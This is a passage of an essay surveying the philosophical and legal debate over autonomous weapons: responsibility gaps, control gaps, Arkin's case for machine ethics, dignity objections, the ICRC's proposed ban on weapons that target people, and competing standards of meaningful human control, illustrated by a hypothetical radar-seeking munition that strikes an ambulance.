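A reader who commented on Robillard's essay made a more practical objection. When a weapon learns what to look for and then fires by itself, so many people have contributed to the result that it may be impossible to tell who should answer for it, even if somebody should. Kiener (2025) agrees that the problem is serious but calls it an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm. In the radar example, they might include the officials who bought the munition without asking how it had performed near civilian transmitters. Each of them could blame someone else. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, thinks the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use such systems as a pretext for giving up responsibility for their own judgement. That would leave a gap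 in practice even if philosophers proved that the commander was responsible all along.

### When is autonomy an excuse?

Königs defines a responsibility gap as a case in which an autonomous system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible for what it does. If an engineer sends out a vehicle whose behaviour she can't control or predict, having made no effort to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders, she is obviously responsible. Autonomy therefore doesn't excuse carelessness, let alone recklessness or malice. Believers in the gap could say that it excuses careful people, but careful people aren't to blame when an ordinary machine causes an accident either. Königs accepts that gaps may exist but thinks nobody has said clearly when they occur.

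The best answer is to compare the machine with the person it replaces. Himmelreich defines a gap as a case where nobody is responsible for what the machine did, but a person who had done the same thing would have been. Königs objects that this depends on details we have to invent about the person. In the radar example, the details are easy to supply. A pilot who was close enough to see the vehicle but fired without looking at it would be at fault. The munition can't be at fault, and the people who made and used it may have taken every reasonable care. Replacing the pilot has removed someone who might have been to blame, but also someone who might have noticed the ambulance, and the second loss may well matter more to the crew's families.

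A comparison with unruly subordinates gives a similar result. Under US Army policy, "commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". When a soldier murders a prisoner against orders, the soldier is to blame for the killing, and the commander may be to blame for poor supervision. If a machine kills the prisoner instead, the commander's share of the blame stays the same, but nobody can bear the soldier's share. It would be unfair to blame the commander for the killing as well just because the machine can't be blamed.

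Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he describes responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can include new kinds of technological entity. An army could treat the munition somewhat like an offender by investigating what it did, taking it out of service and correcting it. But engineers do the same with any faulty device, and this does not tell us whether a person deserves blame. In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon (2025) trace much of the dispute to an older one about the reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment and gratitude that people have in response to each other's behaviour. Someone who thinks that holding others responsible essentially involves resentment will probably think the munition cannot be held responsible, while someone who cares more about correcting behaviour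 may be satisfied with Tigard's account.

Königs adds that gaps would not be very worrying even if they existed. He rejects the two main fears about them, that they would encourage people to behave harmfully and that they would make a war unjust. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. They disagree mostly about a word. Königs had already noted that if "gap" means a *problematic* absence of responsibility, he would say there are no gaps. The important question is whether anything bad follows when careful people cause a death and nobody is to blame, and a definition can't settle it.

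### A tolerable rate of error

Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill civilians without anyone being to blame, and that it may be right to use them anyway. They begin with the example of a bridge that engineers must build to withstand certain conditions, such as vehicles of up to five tonnes and temperatures from -20 to 50 degrees. They call the reliability that morality or law requires of the bridge its tolerance level. If a seven-tonne lorry brings the bridge down, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if a flood expected once in 300 years destroys it, perhaps nobody is responsible, because making the bridge strong enough to survive would have used money that could do more good elsewhere.

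With some products, we learn very little from a single failure. If a patient hallucinates after taking the malaria drug mefloquine, we can't tell whether the drug is acceptably safe until we know how often this happens. If the acceptable rate is one in 1,000, a company whose drug meets that standard may owe the patient compensation, but it isn't blameworthy for selling the drug.

Simpson and Müller would treat weapons the same way. Public authorities would set a tolerance level and license each model after testing, engineers would build to that level, and commanders would keep to the conditions of the licence. If the permitted rate were one civilian attacked for every 100 combatants, nobody would be to blame for those civilian deaths. The weapon would have to put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk would have to be as low as technically feasible.

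The obvious objection is that this is unfair to foreign civilians. Drivers choose to use a bridge, but these civilians never agreed to the weapon, and the army using it protects its own soldiers while leaving the civilians at risk. Simpson and Müller answer with arithmetic partly borrowed from the philosopher James Lenman. If 20 million people each run a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, 40 deaths are expected. Halving everyone's risk would leave 20. Another policy would leave only 11, but would raise the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was. Many would find that unfair even though it saves more lives. A third policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the other half, leaving 10 expected deaths and nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like this, with no risk to the soldiers who stay at home and less risk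 than before to the civilians. Spreading the remaining risk equally would be fairer, but they don't think the technology allows it.

A lower average risk can hide the unfairness that Simpson and Müller want to avoid. Suppose the munition hit fewer civilians overall than pilots do, but always attacked ambulances with that transmitter. Ambulance crews would be like the million people whose risk went up. Simpson and Müller require the army to justify the risk to each person who bears it, and the crews could reasonably reply that they gain nothing from the safety of other civilians. Ambulances, unlike freak floods, are also normal in inhabited areas, so a sensible tolerance level would require the munition to cope with them, and someone would be to blame if it didn't.

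The comparison with an all-human force also assumes that the army would otherwise have sent people. If the army uses munitions for attacks it would never have ordered a pilot to make, civilians may face more risk than before, however accurate each munition is. Simpson and Müller leave open whether such weapons would make it too easy to go to war. They recommend regulation instead of a ban, and their argument requires regulation, because without a tolerance level nobody can say which deaths are excusable.

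### Taking responsibility on

Even if nobody is responsible for a harm, perhaps someone could choose to be. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable for a harm just by saying so, before or after it happens, much as they can permit something just by consenting to it. He rejects an earlier proposal by Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens that commanders accept blame and punishment in advance for any harm their autonomous weapons cause.

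He seems right to separate the two. Suppose the commander in the radar example signed a form before the launch accepting blame for anything the munition did, and then took every reasonable precaution. Punishing the commander for the ambulance would still mean punishing someone who had done nothing wrong. But the signature could create a real duty to meet the families, explain what happened and see that they receive compensation, and a commander who refused would deserve blame for refusing. The arrangement might also save lives, since people who know they will have to explain a decision have a reason to ask more questions before making it.

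A signed promise to accept responsibility works only if the person who signs has some power over the weapon. Otherwise, an army could make a junior operator promise to answer for a target profile that the operator never saw. The promise also has to be voluntary, which is doubtful if refusing would end the operator's career.

Danaher, who warned of the retribution gap in 2016, later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some gaps are welcome. The paper is about choices in which moral considerations conflict and every option sacrifices something important. People who make such choices may carry the burden of them for years. Danaher suggests that handing some of these choices to a machine could spare people this burden, provided we accept that nobody will then be responsible in the usual way.

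Leaving a choice to a machine is most attractive when people have already thought hard about it and no better option exists. The radar example is different, because nobody weighed the ambulance crew's lives against anything. If the army had known that ambulances might enter the area, it would have faced a hard choice between attacking the radars and leaving them to threaten its aircraft. Giving that choice to the munition would only have hidden it, because the munition can't weigh the two options and engineers would have had to decide in advance what it should do. Soldiers might feel better, but their reluctance to make such attacks also helps protect civilians.

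### Whom people blame

Surveys and experiments can show whom people want to blame, but not who deserves it. Participants in Kim and Hinds's experiment blamed the delivery robot more when it was more autonomous, but that doesn't mean the robot deserved more blame or its makers less, since people may misjudge what an engineer could have foreseen. Königs's definition of a responsibility gap doesn't depend on whether the public wants someone to blame. It does seem possible for someone to deserve blame when nobody wants to blame them, or for the public to demand a culprit when there is none.

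Such findings still help predict how people will react to a harm. Some researchers now want principles of meaningful human control to take these ordinary judgements into account, which could help an army give explanations that families will understand. But the judgements should not determine who is responsible, just as public opinion does not determine guilt in court.

### From missing blame to missing control

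Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that the whole debate has concentrated on the wrong thing. There are no responsibility gaps, in their view, but there are machines that put people at unacceptable risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, set out the case more fully. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone deserves blame for a harm only if they can respond to moral reasons and also meet the control and knowledge conditions.
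2. Present machines cannot respond to moral reasons, so they do not deserve blame.
3. If everyone involved in a harm has a good excuse, it was an accident, and no blame is missing.
4. If someone could have prevented it at an earlier stage, they may deserve blame indirectly, as people do for what they did while drunk if they could have stayed sober.
5. So there is no case in which blame is fitting but no person deserves it.
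6. A machine can still cause harm without the sensitivity to moral reasons that would keep the risk acceptable. Where it does, there is a control gap, and people have a duty to close it.

A control gap therefore exists when people lack control they ought to have over a system, whether or not anyone is to blame. In Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's account, the machine can bring things about but doesn't behave the way something able to recognise and act on moral reasons would. They don't expect the machine itself to have this ability, and think it is enough if its design and the people around it keep the risk within acceptable limits.

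In the radar example, the control gap opened before the munition reached the ambulance, and it would have existed even if the ambulance had taken another road. The concept is useful because an army can look for a control gap before anyone dies, but can look for someone to blame only afterwards. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close a control gap: making the machine a moral agent, giving people meaningful human control, safety engineering, and social control. Nobody knows how to make a munition into a moral agent, but engineers could narrow the target profile, and the commander could choose a smaller area or insist on a radio link that shows the operator what the munition is about to hit.

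The argument that blame is never missing is less convincing. Steps 3 and 4 work best when one person either has an excuse or does not. Suppose instead that an engineer tested the profile a little too quickly, an official read the results carelessly, and the commander forgot one question. Each deserves mild criticism, and together they killed an ambulance crew. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention in a footnote that one could define a gap by degrees, as a case where the blame people deserve falls short of how bad the event was. This seems a real possibility, and calling the strike an accident would not adequately describe it. A weapon that depends on many teams of specialists is especially likely to produce such cases.

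The victims of an accident can still ask someone to answer for it. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* considers how people harmed in such cases can make sense of what happened to them. An engineer can close the control gap the next day by changing the profile, but the families will still want to know why nobody changed it sooner. Someone who agrees to answer to them, like Kiener's volunteer, would meet that need, which better engineering cannot do.

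Blame still matters when the problem is framed as one of control. If people have a duty to close control gaps, then anyone who knowingly leaves one open is at fault in the ordinary way. Veluwenkamp's *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Separating them is sensible because they need different remedies. Better records would help an inquiry that can't discover who approved the profile, but an army that can't keep its munitions away from ambulances needs better or fewer munitions.

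### What is left of Sparrow's argument

Sparrow's claim that the commander cannot justly be held responsible is false as a general rule. A commander who launches the munition without asking what else might match its profile is to blame for the result, and even a careful one owes the families an explanation. Sparrow's argument is stronger when a machine does something that would be a crime if a soldier did it, and no careful person could have anticipated its choice. The bombing of the surrendering soldiers may be such a case. But cases in which no one is to blame should be rare, because using a weapon known to be unpredictable can itself be reckless.

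Some responsibility gaps will remain, as will cases in which many people are each slightly at fault. Whether they make it wrong to use a weapon depends on what Sparrow's premise means when it says that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it. If someone must deserve blame for every wrongful death, ordinary war fails the test too, because careful pilots also kill civilians by mistake. It is reasonable, though, to require that someone be able to explain each death and answer for the decision that led to it. An army can meet this demand by deciding before the launch who that person is and giving them the knowledge and authority they need. An army that will not do this should not launch the munition, even if it expects to hit only radars.

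## If machines made fewer mistakes, would human control still matter?

Simpson and Müller would allow autonomous weapons that put civilians at less risk than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks engineers could build them. If he is right, an army that insists on human control will kill some civilians whom autonomous weapons would not have killed. Anyone who wants people in control must dispute Arkin's claim or show that control matters for some reason besides accuracy.

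### Arkin's claim

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin expects machines to behave better in battle than soldiers do, though not perfectly. A machine need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who is in front of it. It feels no fear or anger. It could have better sensors than human eyes and combine more information more quickly. It would also avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already expect. This may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Soldiers might also behave better beside a robot that could report their crimes.

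Much of his evidence is about how badly people behave. In a 2006 survey by the US Surgeon General's Office, about 10% of American soldiers and marines deployed in the Iraq war said they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

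These figures show that soldiers could do better, but not that a machine would. Arkin admits that "daunting problems" remain, including translating the law into a form a machine can use and telling combatants from noncombatants. Several of his reasons also apply to people with good equipment. The crew of a remotely piloted drone are in no danger, so they can wait, and a person could use better sensors as easily as a weapon could. The fair comparison is between a machine and a well-trained person with the same information. The machine's main advantages are then speed and freedom from stress and anger.

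Not all killing of civilians comes from strong feelings. Arkin's own list of motives includes revenge, but also the policies of forcing a population to comply and furthering a war strategically. He wants to build robots that stay within the law whatever their users feel, but the government that owns a robot can change its limits. A robot that feels no anger would also feel no horror at an order to massacre a village.

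To establish Arkin's claim, researchers would have to compare machines with such people on similar missions, in places with civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, against an enemy trying to fool both. No such comparison exists. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who is watching and can intervene. A good record at shooting down missiles is little evidence that a weapon could recognise a wounded man.

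The ICRC also says in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes for civilians. This is a good reason to distrust promises of humane high-tech war, but it does not refute Arkin, because an army with very accurate weapons can still cause devastation if it chooses enough targets. Software has also improved greatly since 2010, so the case for human control should not rest on machines always being worse.

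### Dignity

Some critics think human control would matter even if machines made fewer mistakes. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has judged it to be justified. He thought a trial would likewise be unjust if a program replaced the judge, even if the program usually reached the right verdict. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that a person should have to decide to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each death. He reasoned that if leaving that decision to a machine is inherently wrong, no degree of technical competence could make it right. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons that protected life adequately would still fail to respect dignity, because they could not appreciate the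 value of a life or the significance of losing it.

An artillery shell cannot appreciate these things either. Soldiers killed in a barrage usually die without anyone having thought about them individually, and a soldier who feels only contempt for the enemy may still kill lawfully. If dignity requires the killer to respect the victim, much ordinary warfare violates it.

One reply, that a person fired the shell, does not distinguish it from the autonomous weapon, because a person launched that too. Another reply is that the hateful soldier could have seen his victim as a human being and failed to, whereas with a machine nobody was in a position to try. This distinguishes the machine from the soldier but not from the shell, because gunners firing at a map reference cannot see their victims either.

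A more promising difference is how the weapon selects its victims. Unlike a shell, which hits whoever is there, an autonomous weapon aimed at people sorts them by how they look or move and attacks those who match a target profile. Campaigners call this "digital dehumanisation", as in Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023). The complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to decision-support systems that sort people the same way if somebody approves the results without checking them.

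Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, assessed the dignity argument in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019). She found several senses in which these weapons offend against dignity, but concluded that other weapons do too and that the concept is ambiguous. She therefore advised critics to combine it with other objections. This seems right. Someone who thinks mines also violate dignity can consistently object to both kinds of weapon. But dignity cannot easily support the conclusion Heyns drew from it. Suppose human pilots would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and machines would kill 50. Whoever chose the pilots would have to tell the families of the 50 additional dead that having a human decide mattered more than their relatives' lives.

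### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser imagine a racist who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When their state invades his country, he joins the army and kills only lawful targets, but always out of hatred. He makes no mistakes, yet most people would be disturbed by what he does, which suggests that we care about a killer's reasons as well as his choice of targets. A machine has no moral reasons for anything it does, so on this view even one that always chose correctly would fall short in one respect.

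They also argue that machines could not match human moral judgement, because it can't be written down as a list of rules. Modern systems learn from examples instead, but the three philosophers think judgement also takes something like moral imagination or experience, which they believe robots cannot have. That dispute is partly about performance, while the argument about reasons would apply even if machines performed perfectly.

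An obvious reply is that a weapon, like a bullet, doesn't need reasons of its own, because the people who deploy it can have the right ones. They may want to stop an unjust invasion, for example, and choose the weapon least likely to hurt bystanders. Robillard, who compares a weapon's software to rules carried out by an office full of workers, would presumably look to the reasons of the people who wrote and adopted the rules.

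This reply works well in the radar example. The commander's reason for destroying one enemy radar is a reason for destroying any of them, so it hardly matters which one the munition hits. People are different, because a soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may now be unconscious or trying to surrender. A commander who launched the weapon an hour earlier can't have known what that soldier would be doing, and can only have had reason to think that most of the people it struck would be lawful targets. Artillery officers often have no better reason to fire, so the difference is one of degree. The three philosophers also claim only that killing by machine is deficient in one respect, so someone could agree with them and still think the lives saved justify it.

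### Systematic killing

Arkin counts the absence of emotion as a safeguard. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz dispute this in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023). They point out that some of the darkest episodes in history involved systematic killing, and argue that autonomous weapons reproduce its moral dangers. Such weapons remove restraints on force by encouraging users to devalue the people they target and by weakening users' sense that they are moral agents doing the killing.

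Arkin himself gives some evidence for this. He worries about "numbed killing", in which distance and technology let combatants forget that they are killing people, and gives the example of drone operators in Nevada bombing Iraq and Afghanistan. He concludes that engineers should build restraint into the technology, but Renic and Schwarz think that moving people further from the killing makes the numbness worse.

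Arkin also repeats a famous claim from the Second World War that only 15% of 400 American soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions, though 80% had the chance to. Historians have since disputed the figure. Arkin uses it to show how hard it is to turn people into fighters, but Human Rights Watch regards people's resistance to killing as a protection that machines could not provide. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove this resistance along with the desire for revenge.

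The history Renic and Schwarz cite does not fully support their argument. The organisers of the great systematic killings meant to destroy whole groups of people, and an army that sets tight limits on its weapons does not. Angry soldiers have also committed massacres. But if Renic and Schwarz are right that autonomous weapons make killing easier, commanders may order more attacks. A weapon that makes half as many mistakes per attack will still kill twice as many people by mistake if commanders use it four times as often.

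### What the person is there to do

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic thinks people in the debate have been wrong to ask who should have control, and when, before asking what the control is for. In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), Davidovic lists five purposes and argues that they call for different arrangements for human control.

If the purpose of human control is safety, people should be placed wherever evidence shows that they reduce mistakes. When a ship is shooting down missiles, they may have no place in the final decision. If the purpose is responsibility, the person could be almost anywhere, even in an arbitrarily chosen post, provided everyone knows who it is. Dignity, on most accounts, requires a human to make the final decision before someone is killed. A fourth purpose is consent. People affected by a decision, such as prisoners applying for parole, may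 need to understand the software well enough to challenge it. The fifth is public trust, for which the appearance of control can be enough. A backup driver might reassure pedestrians without making an automated car safer. Davidovic takes no position on whether that is a good reason to have one. The danger is that people who believe somebody is checking may stop asking for proof that the car is safe.

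A person added for one purpose can therefore defeat another. Suppose an air-defence system also shoots at crewed aircraft and, out of respect for the pilots, the army requires that an officer be able to veto each shot. A veto can only stop an attack, so the officer's mistakes will be to stop attacks that should have gone ahead. If the target is a radar, the army loses a military opportunity, but if it is a bomber approaching a city, people in the city may die. If the officer can also override the software's recommendation not to attack, the army has brought back the fear and anger that Arkin wanted to remove. Experiments are needed to find out how often overseers improve on the machine's decisions.

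Human control can also serve these purposes at the same time. An operator who could see what the munition in the radar example was about to hit might have saved the ambulance crew, and would have given the families someone to question. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, calls for carefully classifying the ways people can exert control, because policies that simply demand control are too general to act on.

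### A ban on weapons that target people

The concerns about dignity and reasons are greatest when a weapon targets people directly, and the ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit such weapons. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects operators cannot adequately predict, and to restrict the rest. Its representative told Al-Monitor (2026) that it is not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons. Its August 2026 proposal, *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, would outlaw any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine.

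Its legal case is that a person's status can change in seconds and depends on context. The law protects soldiers who are wounded, unconscious or surrendering, and civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a weapon and raising his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it. The ICRC notes that even states disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium take it as surrender, while the United States and Canada take it as a request to talk. Somebody stealing weapons from a base may be a thief, whom the law protects, or may be helping the enemy. A swarm of weapons that could not recognise surrender or injury might also break the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors.

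Part of this case would weaken if software became good at reading such signs. But the ICRC also argues that the law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that users of these weapons must make that judgement before they know whom the weapon will strike. Someone who agreed with Arkin could answer that a commander may rely on a system with a proven record of sparing people who surrender, just as commanders rely on trained soldiers. The two sides would then disagree about whether a good test record can replace a judgement about the particular person being attacked.

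The practical argument is that autonomous weapons could spread and be misused even if they made no mistakes. According to the ICRC, police forces might use them, though human rights law permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. Governments, armed groups and criminals might buy or modify them. The ICRC says that autonomous weapons can be fairly cheap and easy to develop, and Human Rights Watch fears that abusive governments could use them to frighten protesters. A ban could make the weapons harder to buy, although the governments most likely to misuse them may ignore it. States have agreed to such a ban before, when they prohibited blinding lasers before their use became widespread.

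The August paper names the ethical concern but says little more about it. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, a 2018 ICRC report, explains that worries about human agency, dignity and responsibility are most acute when weapons target people directly. On 3 December 2026, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), an article on the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, raised the ethical claim again and called for an urgent return to the idea of a specific ban on weapons that target people. Two weeks earlier, the ICRC (2026) had expressed regret that a conference of states had failed to agree to negotiate a treaty.

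The ethical and legal arguments support slightly different bans. A weapon that targets tanks kills their crews as mechanically as one that targets infantry, so if it is wrong to let a machine choose who dies, both should be illegal. The legal argument explains much better why the ICRC would prohibit only the weapon that targets infantry, because a tank is a military target by its nature and will probably still be one when the weapon arrives.

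Opponents of a ban can point out that the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. If a weapon can't distinguish a surrendering soldier from a fighting one, commanders may not use it where soldiers are likely to surrender. If engineers one day build a weapon that can, a ban would prevent it from saving the lives it might save. The World Economic Forum (2018) published another objection, that control can fail without any autonomy, for example when a system gives its operators too much information and too little time, or when a drone crew feel detached from their decisions. This is a good argument for regulating non-autonomous systems too, but not for permitting autonomous weapons.

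Other critics think a ban confined to weapons that target people is too narrow. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued for an absolute ban on fully autonomous weapons, and Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports a ban on targeting people but says it is not enough. The radar example supports their view, because the munition targeted radars and would have remained legal under this ban. The ICRC's other proposals would have protected the ambulance crew better, because they would keep the remaining autonomous weapons away from places where civilians are present. The ICRC also interprets existing law as forbidding anyone to activate such a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it. Under that interpretation, the attack would be unlawful if the commander never asked about other transmitters.

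The more accurate machines Arkin hopes for would address only some of these arguments. Machines that recognized surrender more reliably would weaken the legal case for banning weapons that target people. But they would not reduce misuse and could make it worse, because a machine that can reliably tell a fighter from a farmer could probably also learn to pick out protesters.

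## Must a person decide on each attack, or can control lie with commanders and organisations?

People who agree that weapons need human control disagree about how directly a person must be involved in each strike. Campaigners mostly want somebody to judge each attack. Many military writers think an armed force also controls its weapons by choosing targets, testing equipment and training crews beforehand.

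### One judgement for each attack

Article 36 bases its demand on the wording of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty containing many of the rules on targeting. The treaty places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must verify the objective, choose the means and call the attack off if circumstances require it. They must also aim at a specific military objective and judge what destroying it would achieve in the circumstances at the time. Article 36 infers that a person must make a legal judgement about every attack, and that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement. Because these duties fall on people, even a weapon that never missed could not take over the judgement.

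*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing paper for diplomats, lists four elements of control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Its users need accurate information about the result they want, the weapon, and the place where it will operate. A person has to act while that information is still relevant, and there must be some way to intervene in time. People must also be accountable for what they do or fail to do. Roff and Moyes admit it is hard to say how much of each element is enough, and they expect states to settle this politically.

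The requirement for timely intervention is loose, because Roff and Moyes let "timely" mean anything from picoseconds to days and allow another system to intervene instead of a person. A munition that shut itself down on detecting a medical signal might therefore meet the requirement. People would then exercise control mostly through the decision to launch, so it matters a great deal how much one such decision may cover.

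### What counts as one attack

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence, but does not say where one attack ends and another begins. The organisation Article 36 accepts that a single attack can include several strikes on several objects. If a commander knows that a group of enemy armoured vehicles is in one small valley, a weapon that hits them one after another may be carrying out one attack. If the vehicles are scattered across a province, the commander knows less about what is near each of them, and at some point a single judgement cannot sensibly cover them all. The law does not say where that point is, and Roff and Moyes concede that it is unclear how close together the targets must be or how long an attack may last.

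Armies may be tempted to exploit this by calling a weapon's hours-long search of a wide area one attack, so that they need only one approval. A large operation might also look proportionate as a whole even if some of the strikes within it were unlawful. Article 36 fears that the law would come to require less and less human judgement without any change to its wording. National reviews of new weapons might not catch the problem, because the reviewers would be applying the same looser reading of the law. Roff and Moyes therefore want control at the tactical level, where soldiers carry out particular engagements, and not only in orders from the headquarters running the campaign.

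The commander in the radar example did not choose a particular objective, which is a reason not to call the munition's flight one attack, even though it can strike only once. The order covered any radar in 100 square kilometres, and to judge it properly the commander would have had to know what was near every one of them. One could reply that launching the munition was itself a decision upon an attack, so a person did make the judgement the law requires. Article 36 partly accepts this reply, since it says that existing law does not straightforwardly impose a narrow limit. It has a stronger practical argument for such a limit, which is that a commander can better foresee who will be there when the area is smaller and the time is shorter.

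### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on these weapons, wants stricter rules. Drawing on research into how people supervise machines, Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, distinguishes five levels of control:

1. A person thinks about the target before starting any attack.
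2. Software lists possible targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software picks a target, but cannot attack until a person approves.
4. Software picks a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it within a limited time.
5. Software picks a target and attacks without anyone's involvement.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal. Level 2 could be acceptable if people have time to think about each target, though they may be tempted to take whatever is at the top of a ranked list. He rejects the other levels. Level 3 keeps a person in the loop, but he argues that people who receive a single recommendation tend to trust it and stop looking for evidence against it. In one experiment he cites, people supervising Tomahawk missiles at this level were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong.

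He also sets conditions for the commander or operator. They must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area when the attack begins and be able to respond to changes. They must think actively about the attack, have enough time to do so, and be able to stop it quickly.

The line between levels 2 and 3 is less clear than the ranking suggests. Someone with ten minutes and a live picture could examine a single recommendation more carefully than someone with ten seconds could examine a list of five. Sharkey's reasons support a rule about how much time and information a person has, which his levels indicate only roughly.

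Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* raises the opposite objection, that requiring an operator to authorise each attack loses the advantage of autonomy, because human decisions can be slower and prone to mistakes. This objection is serious when missiles are approaching a ship, but much weaker for a munition that circles for two hours, because an operator would usually have a minute to look at an image of the target.

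### A standard that fits existing weapons

Horowitz and Scharre think that conditions like Sharkey's describe a kind of control that soldiers have rarely had. In reply to similar conditions that Sharkey's committee proposed in 2014, they wrote that people have fought without a full view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock. They also hold that a standard should not outlaw weapons already in undisputed use, as such conditions would. A pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers. Soldiers storming a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian.

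Horowitz and Scharre derive three components of meaningful human control from cases like these. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, give people effective control over its use. Horowitz and Scharre do not require that anyone be able to stop the weapon after launch. They also leave open whether people must control each attack, or whether controlling the rules of engagement or the weapon's design could be enough.

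They have found a fault in Sharkey's conditions, because a rule that would forbid most artillery does not identify what is new about autonomy. But the catapult differs from the munition in that its rock lands within seconds, roughly where somebody aimed it, so little can change while it is in the air. Article 36 reasonably argues that a weapon operating for longer may need some means of stopping it. A standard that excluded weapons like the munition would also have ruled out few existing ones, since Horowitz and Scharre had found only one such weapon in service.

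Crootof would also limit how strict the standard can be. She argues that any interpretation of meaningful human control should at least meet the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and that states should reject a definition that increases control but puts soldiers and civilians in more danger. For example, a commander might be able to attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The bomber may keep a person in control for longer, but the guided munition puts no crew in danger and, if it is more accurate, may also harm fewer civilians.

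This principle doesn't settle cases where what is safer for soldiers is more dangerous for civilians. A pilot who flies low to look at a vehicle, for example, accepts a risk to protect whoever is inside. The principle also depends on the existing duties keeping their force. Crootof wants those duties to stop states from interpreting meaningful human control too strictly, whereas Article 36 wants meaningful human control to stop states from interpreting the duties too loosely. If armies begin to treat long searches as single attacks, they could formally meet the duty of proportionality while civilians lost much of its protection.

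### Different control for different weapons

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, think it is a mistake to look for one standard for every weapon. The Dutch government once proposed that commanders could exercise enough control when planning an attack, but this would leave the weapon unrestrained after launch. A rule against all autonomy, however, would outlaw Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets.

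They begin instead with three roles that a person should fill. One is to guard against failure. Even a machine that made fewer mistakes than soldiers on average would make different ones, some of which a person could easily catch. Researchers have, for example, made image-recognition software classify a turtle as a rifle. A person must also be accountable, with enough control over the choice of target for a court to hold them responsible if the attack is a crime. Finally, a person must act as the moral agent, so that a machine does not decide whether somebody lives or dies.

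How closely a person must be involved depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's levels, and would require level 1 or 2 by default while letting states agree on exceptions. A system that only defends against incoming missiles might run at level 4. Level 3 might be enough when people have already chosen the target and an operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas. They would forbid level 5 unless the limits on area and time were so tight that the commander had in effect chosen the target. Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms would generally need stricter control because they are harder to predict.

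The British Brimstone missile shows that armed forces sometimes reach similar conclusions. In one mode, an operator marks out an area on the ground and the missile searches it for targets. An earlier version had only this mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification to let a person select the target with a laser.

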